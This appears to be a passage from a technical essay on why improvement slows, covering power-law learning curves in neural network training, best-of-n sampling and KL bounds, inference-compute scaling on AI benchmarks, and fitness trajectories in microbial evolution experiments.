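For K equally common situations, this is the earlier exponential curve, (1 − 1/K)^D. If the rare situations form a heavy tail, with p_k proportional to k^(−(1+β)), the curve is a power law with exponent β/(1 + β). This is the same formula as for directions with a = 0 and b = 1 + β, where rare situations correspond to shallow directions.

Compare a learner facing 50 equally common situations with one facing a heavy tail with β = 1. In the second case, the commonest situation makes up 61% of encounters, the next 15% and the next 7%. The chance that the next encounter is unfamiliar is:

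| Encounters so far | 50 equally common situations | Heavy tail, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 60% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |
| 100 | 13% | 6.9% |
| 1,000 | below 0.000001% | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0.69% |

The second learner starts well ahead because it quickly meets the few situations that matter most. Later, the total number of encounters must quadruple each time the error halves, although the learner still masters each new situation as quickly as before. Novikov concludes that a learning curve gives more information about the environment than about the learner.

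This learner only memorises, and Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) object in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* that memorisation cannot explain how a model improves on inputs it has never seen. They trained networks on strings from an artificial grammar, in which each symbol expands into a group of lower-level symbols, which expand in turn. The rule frequencies in one layer of the grammar were heavy-tailed, so some expansions were much rarer than others.

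When the networks had to classify whole strings, the error eventually fell with the exponent β/(1 + β). In a two-layer grammar with 25 symbols and 25 rules per symbol, it takes well over 625 examples for this power law to appear, and with 100 of each it takes well over 10,000. When the networks had to predict the last symbol of a string, which is closer to what language models do, the layered structure of the grammar determined the exponent, and the heavy tail affected only the details of the curve. A heavy tail of rare words is therefore not enough to predict how a language model's loss will fall.

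### A power law from the output layer

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, get a power law without any heavy tail in the data. Their explanation starts from the last layer of a language model, which gives every possible next word a score y. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}$$

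Training usually minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. In ordinary text the next word is often fairly predictable, so a good model has to put most of the probability on a few words. With softmax, this requires the scores of those words to be far above the others.

In the toy model, a single-layer student network learns to reproduce the probabilities of a fixed teacher network with the same layout. Liu and colleagues noticed that the student's weights soon pointed in nearly the same direction as the teacher's and then mostly grew. After that, the standard deviation s of the student's scores is enough to describe its progress.

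When the teacher's predictions are nearly certain and the student's spread, s, is large but still far below the teacher's, the remaining loss is proportional to 1/s. With two possible answers, the student's prediction is uncertain only when its two scores are within about one unit of each other. If all the scores double, about half as many inputs meet this condition, so the loss halves.

The rest is calculus. The slope of 1/s is proportional to 1/s², and gradient descent moves s at a speed proportional to the slope:

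$$\frac{ds}{d\tau} \propto \frac{1}{s^2} \qquad\text{so}\qquad s \propto \tau^{1/3} \qquad\text{and}\qquad L \propto \tau^{-1/3}$$

Each halving of the loss multiplies the total training required by eight, so the loss falls at a rate proportional to its fourth power.

In the simulations, students learned from teachers with 128 possible answers and spreads from about 0.6 to about 600. The loss fell almost exponentially with the smallest spreads and as a power law with the largest. When Liu and colleagues computed the loss directly for a teacher with a spread of 100, it fell as s^−1.15 rather than s^−1, and the slope fell as s^−2.26 rather than s^−2. These figures imply a time exponent of about 0.35, so the approximation is decent but not exact. The one-third law also appeared with heavy-tailed data, with extra layers and in a network that recognised handwritten digits.

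They then tested it on Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies from many stages of training. For each model, they fitted the loss with a power of τ plus a constant, and the exponents were very close to 1/3. When they subtracted the constants, the curves for models of different sizes coincided. OLMo, another family of language models, gave similar results.

The tests support the exponent better than they support the derivation. In Pythia, the spread of the scores grew at about the predicted rate at first, then stopped growing while the loss kept falling as before. Liu and colleagues attribute the later improvement to weights changing direction rather than growing. They saw the same thing in the toy model when they added weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights. The derivation does not cover this case, and they give only a heuristic reason why the exponent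 should stay at 1/3.

The fitted exponent also depends on the constant that represents the lowest loss the model can reach. Liu and colleagues think an early scaling study may have found an exponent as low as 0.095 because it assumed that the loss could fall to zero. The later Chinchilla study allowed for a floor and found an exponent of 0.28 for data. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.28 and 1/3 to that study's changing learning rates, which made the amount of data an imperfect measure of τ.

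### Features that share space

Language models represent many more features than they have dimensions, so the features have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied its effect on a student model that had to learn how strongly a teacher model weighted each of 1,024 features, some of them much rarer than others.

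When the student had a separate dimension for each feature, it learned the common features first and the rare ones last. The exponent matched the formula for independent directions, with feature frequency in place of curvature. For example, if frequencies fall as k^(−1.1) and all features matter equally, the exponent is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, so halving the loss takes about 2,000 times as much training.

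Next, Chen and colleagues mixed the same features at random into fewer dimensions, typically between 128 and 512. The exponent rose to about 1 and stayed there when they varied the frequencies, the teacher's weights or the number of dimensions. At that rate, doubling the training time halves the loss. Mixing gives every part of the student a signal from both common and rare features, so the student learns all the features together. At a training time of 1,000, the student with separate dimensions had learned only about 400 features, while the student with mixed features had made progress on all 1,024.

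This advantage exists only in the middle of training. A student with too few dimensions cannot reproduce the teacher perfectly, so its loss eventually levels off above zero. The exponent of 1 comes from simulations and has not been derived. Chen and colleagues found that it appears only when the student has an adjustable offset and a function that cuts off negative outputs, but they do not explain why.

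### What would separate the explanations

These accounts conflict on language models. Such models rely on superposition, so if the superposition result applied directly, their loss would fall towards its floor as 1/τ. In the fits to Pythia and OLMo, it falls as τ^(−1/3). Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore worked on both papers.

The superposition and softmax results may be compatible. The superposition model uses squared error and has no softmax. When several processes contribute to a loss, the one with the smallest decay exponent eventually dominates. Superposition might stop rare features from slowing training, which would leave softmax as the slowest part. This is speculation, and a corpus with a heavy enough tail could still produce a term that falls more slowly than τ^(−1/3).

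Measuring the exponent more precisely would not show which mechanism causes the slowdown, because softmax, a heavy tail with β = 0.5, and learning the boundary of a region in two dimensions all give 1/3. Novikov makes the more general point that heavy-tailed frequencies, a suitable range of curvatures, and an average over learners of different speeds can all produce the same power law.

It would be more useful to change one ingredient at a time or to look at parts of the loss separately.

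| Account | If rare items become rarer still | If the correct answers become less certain | Loss on the commonest items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent directions or situations | Exponent changes | Exponent stays the same | Soon close to zero |
| Softmax | Exponent stays at 1/3 | Power law gives way to faster decay | Still falls slowly |
| Superposition | Exponent stays near 1 | No prediction, since the model has no softmax | Falls together with the loss on rare items |

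The last column looks the most practical for a large language model, because it needs only saved copies of the model and a way to sort test words by how common their contexts are. If the loss on very common, predictable words still falls as τ^(−1/3) late in training, rare situations cannot fully explain the slowdown.

The cause of the slowdown affects what a developer should do about it. If rare situations are the cause, the remedy is to include more of them in the training data, but more varied data would help less if the cause is softmax. Liu and colleagues suggest avoiding strong weight decay, looking for optimisers that are better at turning the weights, and redesigning the output layer so that it doesn't choose among the whole vocabulary at once.

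### Changing the optimiser

In ordinary gradient descent, the steps get shorter as the slope gets gentler. Lavie and colleagues analysed a method that divides the gradient by its length, so every step covers the same distance. In the limit of small steps, the weights follow the same path as in ordinary gradient descent, but at a different speed.

Suppose the loss would ordinarily fall as τ^(−r), and write g for the gradient. Under gradient descent with small steps, the squared length of the gradient equals the speed at which the loss falls, so it is proportional to τ^(−(r+1)). Now let t be the distance travelled. With steps of fixed length, τ advances at the rate

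$$\frac{d\tau}{dt} = \frac{1}{|g|} \propto \tau^{(r+1)/2}$$

The solution to this equation depends on r. If r is below 1, the loss falls as t to the power −2r/(1 − r), a faster power law. If r is exactly 1, the loss falls exponentially. If r is above 1, the solution reaches zero in a finite time.

In the formula for independent directions, r is 1 whenever a = 0.5, so the loss in the worked example decays exponentially instead of as a power law. Because the loss is 1/(8τ), the gradient has length 1/(2.83τ). τ therefore grows as e^(2.83t), and the loss falls as e^(−2.83t).

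This cannot continue indefinitely with steps of finite length. As the gradient shrinks, dividing by its length raises the effective learning rate, which eventually reaches the limit of 2/λ for the steepest direction. In the example, with steps of length 0.01, this happens after about 220 steps, when the loss is near 0.0018. After that, the earlier power law applies again.

Ordinary gradient descent with the same initial step length would take about 7,200 steps to reach the same loss. But with a constant learning rate of 1, half the limit, it would take about 70. In this noiseless example, normalising the gradient mainly makes up for a learning rate that is too low.

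Lavie and colleagues also tested the theory on image-recognition networks, simplified so that their features stayed fixed during training. They measured b at about 1.8 and a at about −0.325, which gives an ordinary exponent of about 0.08 and a normalised one of about 0.18. Halving the loss would take about 4,000 times as much training at the ordinary exponent and about 45 times as much at the normalised one. As predicted, the loss fell faster at first, but its slope moved back towards the ordinary one when the effective learning rate stopped rising. Lavie and colleagues present the method as a way to study the mechanism and do not recommend it as a practical optimiser.

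The same calculation applied to the one-third law gives a loss proportional to 1/t. Liu and colleagues trained their toy model with Adam, a widely used optimiser that also rescales its steps, and still found an exponent of 1/3. They say further study is needed to explain why Adam behaves like plain gradient descent here.

### Plateaus that end

When a loss is a sum of independent exponential terms, every term falls from the start and the fastest ones finish first, so the total falls more and more slowly. A temporary plateau, where progress stalls and then speeds up again, therefore requires some interaction between the things being learned.

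Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, describe one such interaction in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the rewards that its own actions earn. Their simplest case has two tasks. In each, the system chooses between two actions, and only one earns a reward. J₁ and J₂ are the probabilities of choosing correctly. Both tasks share one adjustable number, which favours the same action in both, but the tasks need opposite actions. The learning equations are

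$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = 2u_1^2 - u_1u_2, \qquad \frac{dJ_2}{dt} = 2u_2^2 - u_1u_2, \qquad u_i = J_i(1-J_i)$$

The quantity u is the strength of the learning signal from a task. It is close to zero when the system has nearly mastered the task, because there is little left to learn, and when the system nearly always fails, because it rarely receives a reward. The product u₁u₂ is the interference. Task 1 gets worse whenever its signal is less than half as strong as task 2's.

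Starting from success rates of 10% and 30%, the equations give:

| Time | Task 1 | Task 2 | Speed of the combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.067 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.076 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.022 |
| 14 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.011 |
| 22 | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.062 |
| 26 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.080 |

Task 2 improves first and lowers performance on task 1. Once task 2 is nearly finished, its signal fades and task 1 can recover, but by then the system rarely gets task 1 right, so it has little to learn from. At time 14, most of the progress on task 1 is still to come, even though the curve appears to be approaching a ceiling at about half the possible total.

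The plateau lasts longer the further the weaker task has fallen. With task 2 fully learned, task 1 takes about 54 units of time to climb from 1% to 50% success, and about 506 units from 0.1%. Schaul and colleagues found that one in five of their simulated runs passed through a stretch where the combined speed was at most 0.00001. In the two-task equations, that speed corresponds to a success rate of about 0.2% on the neglected task.

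Plateaus in this model require both interference between tasks and learning from the system's own actions. They disappeared when each task had its own network, or when the system learned from random actions instead of its own. They also disappeared under supervised learning, where a teacher supplies the correct action, because the signal from a task is then strongest when performance is worst. With eight competing tasks, the system typically learned a few at the start and then the rest one at a time, with each plateau much longer than the one before.

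The later superposition experiments are consistent with this explanation, although Chen and colleagues were not testing ray interference. The features in their experiments interfere heavily, but the student learns from correct answers and its loss falls smoothly through the middle of training. Novikov acknowledges that his model leaves out interference, so it cannot produce this type of plateau.

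Supervised networks can still have plateaus for other reasons. Schaul and colleagues point to earlier work on networks made of several purely linear layers, which learn one pattern at a time with plateaus in between. They caution that the resemblance may be superficial, since it is unclear whether learning one pattern in those networks undoes progress on another.

Averaging over many runs can hide these plateaus, because different runs stall at different times. Schaul and colleagues therefore recommend looking at individual runs and, where possible, at each task separately. If the tasks are not known in advance, a developer can try a larger network or train on a fixed dataset. If the plateau then disappears, ray interference was probably the cause.

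## Why sampling and selection slow down

A company can improve a language model's answers without changing its weights by sampling several answers and keeping the one that a grader scores highest. This is called best-of-n, where n is the number of answers sampled, and it is one of the simplest search methods. Returns diminish as n grows, even though each sample takes the same amount of compute and comes from the same distribution.

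### The odds of a new record

Suppose the scores are independent and never tie. Each of the first n draws is equally likely to be the best of them, so the n-th draw sets a record with probability 1/n. The tenth draw does so one time in ten and the thousandth one time in a thousand, whatever the distribution of scores. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of records:

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n} \approx \ln n + 0.58$$

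That comes to 2.9 records after 10 draws, 5.2 after 100, 7.5 after 1,000 and 9.8 after 10,000.

The same argument limits how often best-of-n can beat one ordinary answer. The ordinary answer is the best of all n + 1 answers with probability 1/(n + 1), so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1), which is 91% for n = 10 and 99% for n = 100. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that n/(n + 1) is an upper limit when the model can give the same answer more than once.

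### How much a record adds

When the n-th draw sets a record, it beats the old one by the gap between the best and second-best of the n scores. The average gain from the n-th draw is therefore 1/n times the average gap, which depends on the upper tail of the distribution.

With exponentially distributed scores, the distance is always one standard deviation on average, because the part of the tail above any level has the same shape as the whole. The gains are then 1/n, and the best score grows as ln n. A normal distribution has a tail that gets steeper. At m standard deviations above the mean, it falls off roughly like an exponential with a mean of 1/m, so the gain per draw is about 1/(nm):

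$$\frac{dm}{dn} \approx \frac{1}{n\,m} \qquad\text{so}\qquad m \approx \sqrt{2\ln n}$$

This is only a rough guide, since it gives 4.3 for 10,000 draws when the correct figure is 3.85.

The table adds a bounded distribution, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a heavy-tailed one, in which the chance of a score above x is x⁻³ for x above 1. Each entry is the expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean.

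| Draws | Bounded | Normal | Exponential | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 1.70 | 2.51 | 4.19 | 5.53 |
| 1,000 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 6.49 | 13.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.73 | 3.85 | 8.79 | 32.0 |

After ten draws, the best values from the four distributions are still close together, and the heavy-tailed distribution's is lower than the exponential's. Someone who has seen only ten answers therefore knows very little about how good the best of ten thousand would be.

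Repeated sampling can produce several of the earlier rate equations without any learning. For the bounded scores, the expected gap to the ceiling is 1/(n + 1), so it closes at a rate proportional to its own square, as in Thurstone's typing data. For the exponential scores, the best score follows the logarithmic equation, which has no ceiling. In the heavy-tailed case, the best score grows as the cube root of n, so its growth rate is inversely proportional to the square of its current level.

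### Counting the pressure in nats

Researchers often plot the gain from best-of-n against KL divergence, so that they can compare it with training. To find the KL, rank every answer the model could give from worst to best and let u be an answer's position on a scale from 0 to 1. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. All n draws fall below u with probability uⁿ, so the best of them has a density of nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL is the average logarithm of this density:

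$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n + (n-1)\,E[\ln u] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step uses the fact that ln u averages −1/n for the best of n draws.

Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound, because it assumes that the model never gives the same answer twice. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. With 1,000 draws the formula gives 5.9 nats, but the actual KL is about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because the policy almost always gives the good answer, which the original model gave half the time. More draws can't raise the KL above ln 2.

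They also show that if no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With δ at one in a million, the error for ten draws is below 0.0002 nats. For a thousand draws, the bound is almost 2 nats, which is too loose to be much use. The formula is safest for long answers and modest n.

For normally distributed scores, the KL also limits the gain that any method can achieve. Write q for the starting policy, p for the optimised one and s for the score, measured from the starting average. For any positive number λ,

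$$\lambda\,E_p[s] \le \mathrm{KL} + \ln E_q\!\left[e^{\lambda s}\right]$$

This holds because the KL divergence between p and a version of q reweighted by e^(λs) cannot be negative. If the scores have a standard deviation of σ, the last term is λ²σ²/2. Dividing by λ gives

$$E_p[s] \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest when λ is √(2KL)/σ, which gives

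$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

Doubling the gain therefore takes at least four times the KL. Best-of-n comes close to the limit:

| Draws | KL from the formula | Gain from best-of-n (in σ) | Limit at that KL (in σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 4.05 |

No other method could gain much more from the same number of nats, but another method might need far less computation, because each row of the table takes ten times as many draws as the row above and adds only about 2.3 nats.

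For any score between 0 and some maximum R, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar limit of R√(KL/2). This limit reaches R at a KL of 2 nats, or about 19 draws. Beyond that point it adds no information, because the score cannot exceed R anyway.

Neither limit covers exponential or heavy tails. With exponential scores, the gain from many draws is about KL + 0.58 standard deviations, so each extra nat of KL adds the same amount. With heavy-tailed scores, each extra nat adds more than the one before. In both cases, each extra draw still adds less than the one before. The limits also apply only to the score used for selection. When that score is a flawed proxy, the true gain may be smaller or negative.

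### Search that builds on its last success

In best-of-n, every draw starts from scratch. Cumulative search, such as evolution or a programmer revising a program, instead makes small changes to the current version and keeps the ones that help, so the 1/n rule no longer applies. If helpful changes stayed equally common and equally large, progress would be linear. Cumulative search therefore slows down only when helpful changes become rarer, smaller or harder to keep.

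In a population of microbes, the speed of adaptation is roughly the number of helpful mutations available, multiplied by the chance that each one spreads and by its benefit. Most new mutations die out by accident while only a few cells carry them, and a mutation's chance of surviving this stage is roughly proportional to its benefit.

Suppose first that every mutation has a fixed benefit s, whatever else the organism carries. It then spreads at a rate ks, where k is a constant, so the large benefits arrive early and the small ones late. If small benefits of every size are about equally common, the benefit still to come after a long time t is proportional to

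$$\int_0^\infty s\,e^{-kst}\,ds = \frac{1}{(kt)^2}$$

This is the same kind of sum as in gradient training, with a mutation's benefit in place of the curvature.

The benefits may also shrink as the organism improves, often along a straight line. This is the diminishing-returns epistasis that Berger and Postma examined; epistasis means that a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are present. If the benefit is proportional to the gap x, the speed depends on what else declines with it:

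| Proportional to the gap | Speed | Gap after a long time |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | x | Exponential decay |
| Benefit and chance of spreading | x² | t⁻¹ |
| Benefit, chance of spreading and number of helpful mutations | x³ | t^(−1/2) |

*Epistasis and evolution* (Johnson, Reddy and Desai, 2023) reviews evidence from bacteria, yeast and viruses. In the *E. coli* population that biologists have followed longest, adaptation slowed mainly because helpful mutations brought smaller benefits, not because they became scarce. But the rule has exceptions. In one experiment with four distantly related *E. coli* strains, the less fit of two closely related variants adapted faster, as expected, but fitness did not predict which of the four strains would adapt fastest. Some pairs of helpful mutations also have a larger combined effect than the sum of their separate effects.

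### When improvements compete

Microbes that reproduce by division cannot combine mutations from two parents. If two strains each acquire a different helpful mutation at about the same time, one strain usually displaces the other and the displaced strain's mutation is lost, an effect called clonal interference.

In an asexual population, beneficial mutations that arise in different organisms compete instead of combining (clonal interference), so the gain from having more of them at once diminishes. Suppose ten mutants appear together, their benefits follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1%, and the fittest one always wins. The winner's benefit is 2.9% on average, while combining all ten mutations would give about 10%. With a hundred mutants, the figures are 5.2% and 100%. In effect, each step is best-of-n sampling, and the other improvements are lost.

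Clonal interference, the competition between helpful mutations in different lineages, can make the long-run fitness curve flatten less. In *How microscopic epistasis and clonal interference shape the fitness trajectory*, Boffi, Guo and colleagues (2024) simulated populations of up to 100 million bacteria with 1,000 genes each. They modelled the gap between fitness and its ceiling as proportional to (1 + at)^(−c), where a sets the timescale and a larger c means a faster approach to the ceiling. Without interactions between genes, raising the mutation rate from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ raised c from about 1.85 to 2.6. Fitness rose less per mutation tried, but the curve flattened less because interference filtered out mutations with small benefits. The population therefore reached a given fitness in fewer, larger steps and had more helpful mutations left. With moderate interactions between genes, c stayed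 at about 0.8 whatever the mutation rate.

### Why benefits shrink in fitter organisms

Diminishing-returns epistasis describes the pattern without explaining it. The model of Boffi and colleagues offers an explanation that doesn't assume the pattern in advance. Each gene i has a state α_i of +1 or −1, and fitness is

$$F = \sum_i h_i\,\alpha_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,\alpha_i\,\alpha_j + \text{constant}$$

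The h terms are the separate effects of each gene, and the J terms are interactions between pairs of genes. Both are random, and each gene interacts with about 5% of the others. Physicists use the same kind of equation for spin glasses, materials whose atomic magnets pull on one another in conflicting directions.

Random interactions between genes can produce diminishing returns. Suppose a gene has no effect of its own but interacts with ten others, and each interaction adds or subtracts one unit of fitness. A mutation in the gene reverses all ten effects. In an average organism, five interactions help and five hurt, so the mutation doesn't change its fitness. An organism with seven harmful interactions and three helpful ones gains 8 units from the mutation, while one with eight helpful and two harmful loses 12. Fitter organisms tend to have more helpful interactions, so a random mutation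 tends to do them more harm.

The interactions also keep creating small opportunities for improvement, because each mutation that spreads slightly shifts the effects of all the genes it interacts with, and some slightly harmful changes become slightly helpful. The population then needs many more steps to reach a peak and gains less from each one. As Boffi and colleagues strengthened the interactions, the exponent c fell from around 2 to around 0.5. Each halving of the gap eventually multiplies the total time by 1.4 when c is 2, and by 4 when c is 0.5.

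In these simulations, the average benefit fell linearly as fitness rose. This means that many small interactions between genes can produce diminishing-returns epistasis, so a model that includes them doesn't have to assume it. The model still doesn't reproduce the very slow adaptation of bacteria in the longest-running experiment. Boffi and colleagues suggest that real gene interactions may have a structure that random ones lack.

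Simple chemistry offers another explanation. Johnson and colleagues give a formula for the output J of a pathway in which two enzymes work one after the other. With the constants set to convenient values, it becomes

$$J = \frac{1}{1/E_1 + 1/E_2}$$

where E₁ and E₂ are the activities of the enzymes. Keep E₂ at 1 and double E₁ repeatedly from 1. The output goes from 0.50 to 0.67, 0.80 and 0.89, towards a ceiling of 1. Every mutation has the same effect on its enzyme, yet each raises the output by less than the one before, because the other enzyme increasingly limits the pathway. With E₂ = 1, the formula is J = E₁/(1 + E₁), which has the same form as Thurstone's typing curve.

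Jaeger, Fitzgerald and Harms (2026), in *Epistasis*, argue that biochemists should generally treat epistasis as the error of a model that adds up the effects of mutations. In the example, the first doubling of E₁ adds 0.167 to the output, so that model would predict 0.833 after two doublings. The actual output is 0.80. The difference of −0.033 counts as epistasis, even though the two mutations don't interfere with each other and the formula for the pathway fully explains the result. Jaeger and colleagues describe an earlier simulation of *E. coli* metabolism in which growth levelled off in this way as the enzymes improved. Its creators proposed that a second enzyme, which could not improve as freely, had become the bottleneck.

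If a bottleneck is the cause, the ceiling applies only to changes in the same part of the pathway. When E₁ is 8, doubling it again adds 0.05 to the output, while doubling E₂ adds 0.71. Doubling E₂ at the start would have added only 0.17, so raising E₁ has increased the benefit of doubling E₂. If random interactions are the cause instead, the benefits of most changes shrink as fitness rises.

The scatter around the trend also helps to separate the accounts. If fitness depends smoothly on one underlying quantity, two mutations that have the same effect in one organism should have the same effect in another. If the decline comes from random interactions, mutations whose effects decline more steeply should also show more scatter around the trend. Johnson and colleagues report that this second prediction fits data from a yeast experiment in which researchers built 875 of the 1,024 possible combinations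 of ten mutations. The result favours the account based on many interactions in that experiment, though bottlenecks may well matter elsewhere.

### Larger token budgets

Language models can search too, by working on a problem for longer and submitting several answers. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, measured how the returns fall off. They gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far more tokens (the small units of text a model reads and writes) than evaluators usually allow. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half the runs they received feedback on whether each answer was right.

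| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
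| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The last column divides the gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget. This matters for TerminalBench, where the gain was only 1.3 points but the budget grew by only 37%. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if, at the largest budget, it rises by less than 1 point per tenfold increase. By this test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench, and all ten models in a related set of hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. The FrontierMath figure is less certain because it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

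An attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even when the model did not identify which one. The curves show the best result so far, so they cannot fall. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, scores were lower on most benchmarks.

The spread of difficulty within a benchmark can explain much of this variety. Suppose a model solves a given task with probability p on each independent try. After k tries, the task is still unsolved with probability (1 − p)^k. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the tasks, the unsolved share is

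$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

which keeps shrinking. If half the tasks have p = 0.5 and the other half have p = 0, the score is within 0.05 points of 50% after ten tries and never passes it. Real tries within one attempt are not independent, since the model sees its earlier work, but the same reasoning applies. A score stops rising when the model has almost no chance on the tasks that are left.

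The results fit this explanation fairly well. Newer models solved tasks that older ones never did, and on FrontierMath the two oldest models levelled off while most of the others kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when models received feedback on whether their answers were right, and 8.3 points when they did not.

### Automated research campaigns

*ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a cumulative search system built at Morgan Stanley. It uses a language model to propose experiments, run them and keep notes for the next round. It ran campaigns, usually of 50 experiments each, on GPU code, the training of small language models and traffic forecasting. The best result improved quickly over the first 15 experiments and was typically within 5% of its final value by experiment 25 to 30.

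This is weaker evidence of exhaustion than it seems. If the 50 experiments were independent draws, half the time the best would be among the first 25. The system was also instructed to explore freely while more than 20 experiments remained, and then to concentrate on promising directions. That shift comes at experiment 30, about where the curves flatten.

Five per cent is also a wide margin in the language-model task, where lower scores are better. Five campaigns with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and identical starting materials ended between 0.964 and 1.020. A much simpler program, which made one change at a time and kept it only if the score improved, also reached 1.020, about 5% above the full system's main result of 0.970. A campaign could therefore be within 5% of its final value before gaining most of its advantage over the simple program.

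The simple program improved its result three times in 50 tries. Fifty independent draws would beat their previous best 3.5 times on average, so three improvements is about what blind sampling would produce. On the traffic task, the program did worse than a single request to the same model, with an error of 0.0278 compared with 0.0269. Hogan and colleagues attribute this to its starting point, since a search that accepts only immediate improvements can get stuck near a poor design. But this compares one run of each method, so the difference could be luck.

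Changing the model improved the score far more than repeating the search would have. The five GPT-5.2 campaigns averaged 0.994, with a standard deviation of 0.025. If such results are normally distributed, the best (lowest) score from 50 campaigns would be about 0.94. A single campaign with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.758, more than nine standard deviations below the GPT-5.2 average. It cost about $200 in model fees instead of $150. Five campaigns are too few to estimate the tail of the distribution well, but the tail would have to be very heavy for reruns to reach 0.758.

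## Telling a ceiling from slow growth without one

Knowing why improvement is slowing is rarely enough to tell whether it will stop. Gradient training and repeated sampling can each produce curves with or without a ceiling, and the two kinds look alike over a short run. A better test is to fit both kinds of curve to the early part of a run, extend them over the later part and compare their errors. The later data must play no part in choosing the curves or their constants.

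A model's close fit to data the analyst already has is weaker evidence than an accurate forecast of held-back data, because the analyst chose the constants to produce that fit. Two or three adjustable constants are usually enough to match one smooth slowdown. The held-back stretch must also be long enough for the rival forecasts to differ by more than the measurement error. The twelve-hour agent runs were poor tests because their held-back stretches were too short for this.

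### Fifty thousand generations of bacteria

The best-known case is a laboratory experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. Lenski (2017), in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, describes the routine. Every day the laboratory moves 1% of each population into fresh medium, where the cells multiply until the glucose runs out, after about 6.7 generations. It also freezes samples that it can later revive, so evolved bacteria can compete against their ancestors. Fitness is the evolved bacteria's growth rate divided by the ancestor's in such a contest. If the ancestor doubles five times while the evolved bacteria double eight times, the evolved bacteria's fitness is 1.6.

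Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-term dynamics of adaptation in asexual populations*, fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations. With w for fitness and t for generations, they are

$$w = 1 + \frac{0.7007\,t}{t + 4431} \qquad\text{and}\qquad w = (0.00515\,t + 1)^{0.0950}$$

The first is a hyperbola with a ceiling of 1.7007. Its gap, 1.7007 − w, equals 3105/(t + 4431), and its speed is 3105/(t + 4431)². The speed is therefore the squared gap divided by 3105:

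$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{(1.7007 - w)^2}{3105}$$

This is Thurstone's typing equation with different constants. The second curve is a power law with no ceiling. Differentiating it gives 0.000489 times the bracket raised to the power −0.905. The bracket itself is w raised to the power 1/0.095, or about 10.53, so

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 0.000489\,w^{-9.53}$$

Under this equation, a population with twice the fitness improves about 740 times more slowly.

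| Generation | Hyperbola | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.13 | 1.19 |
| 5,000 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| 50,000 | 1.64 | 1.70 |
| 100,000 | 1.67 | 1.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

The power law and the hyperbola cross twice and are never more than about 0.06 apart during the 50,000 generations of data. The power law passes the hyperbola's ceiling at about generation 51,800, just after the data end.

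Wiser and colleagues reported that the hyperbola had a correlation of 0.969 with the data and the power law 0.986. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, point out that these correlations were calculated using averages over the populations, although the curves were fitted to data from the separate populations. Using the separate measurements throughout, and a slightly different power law, they found that the hyperbola explains 68.2% of the variation and the power law 70.1%, a difference small enough to be weak evidence on whether evolution has a limit.

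The curves differed more clearly in their forecasts. When Wiser and colleagues fitted them to shorter stretches of data, such as the first 20,000 generations, the hyperbola consistently underestimated the later gains, while the power law predicted them well.

### The test at 60,000 generations

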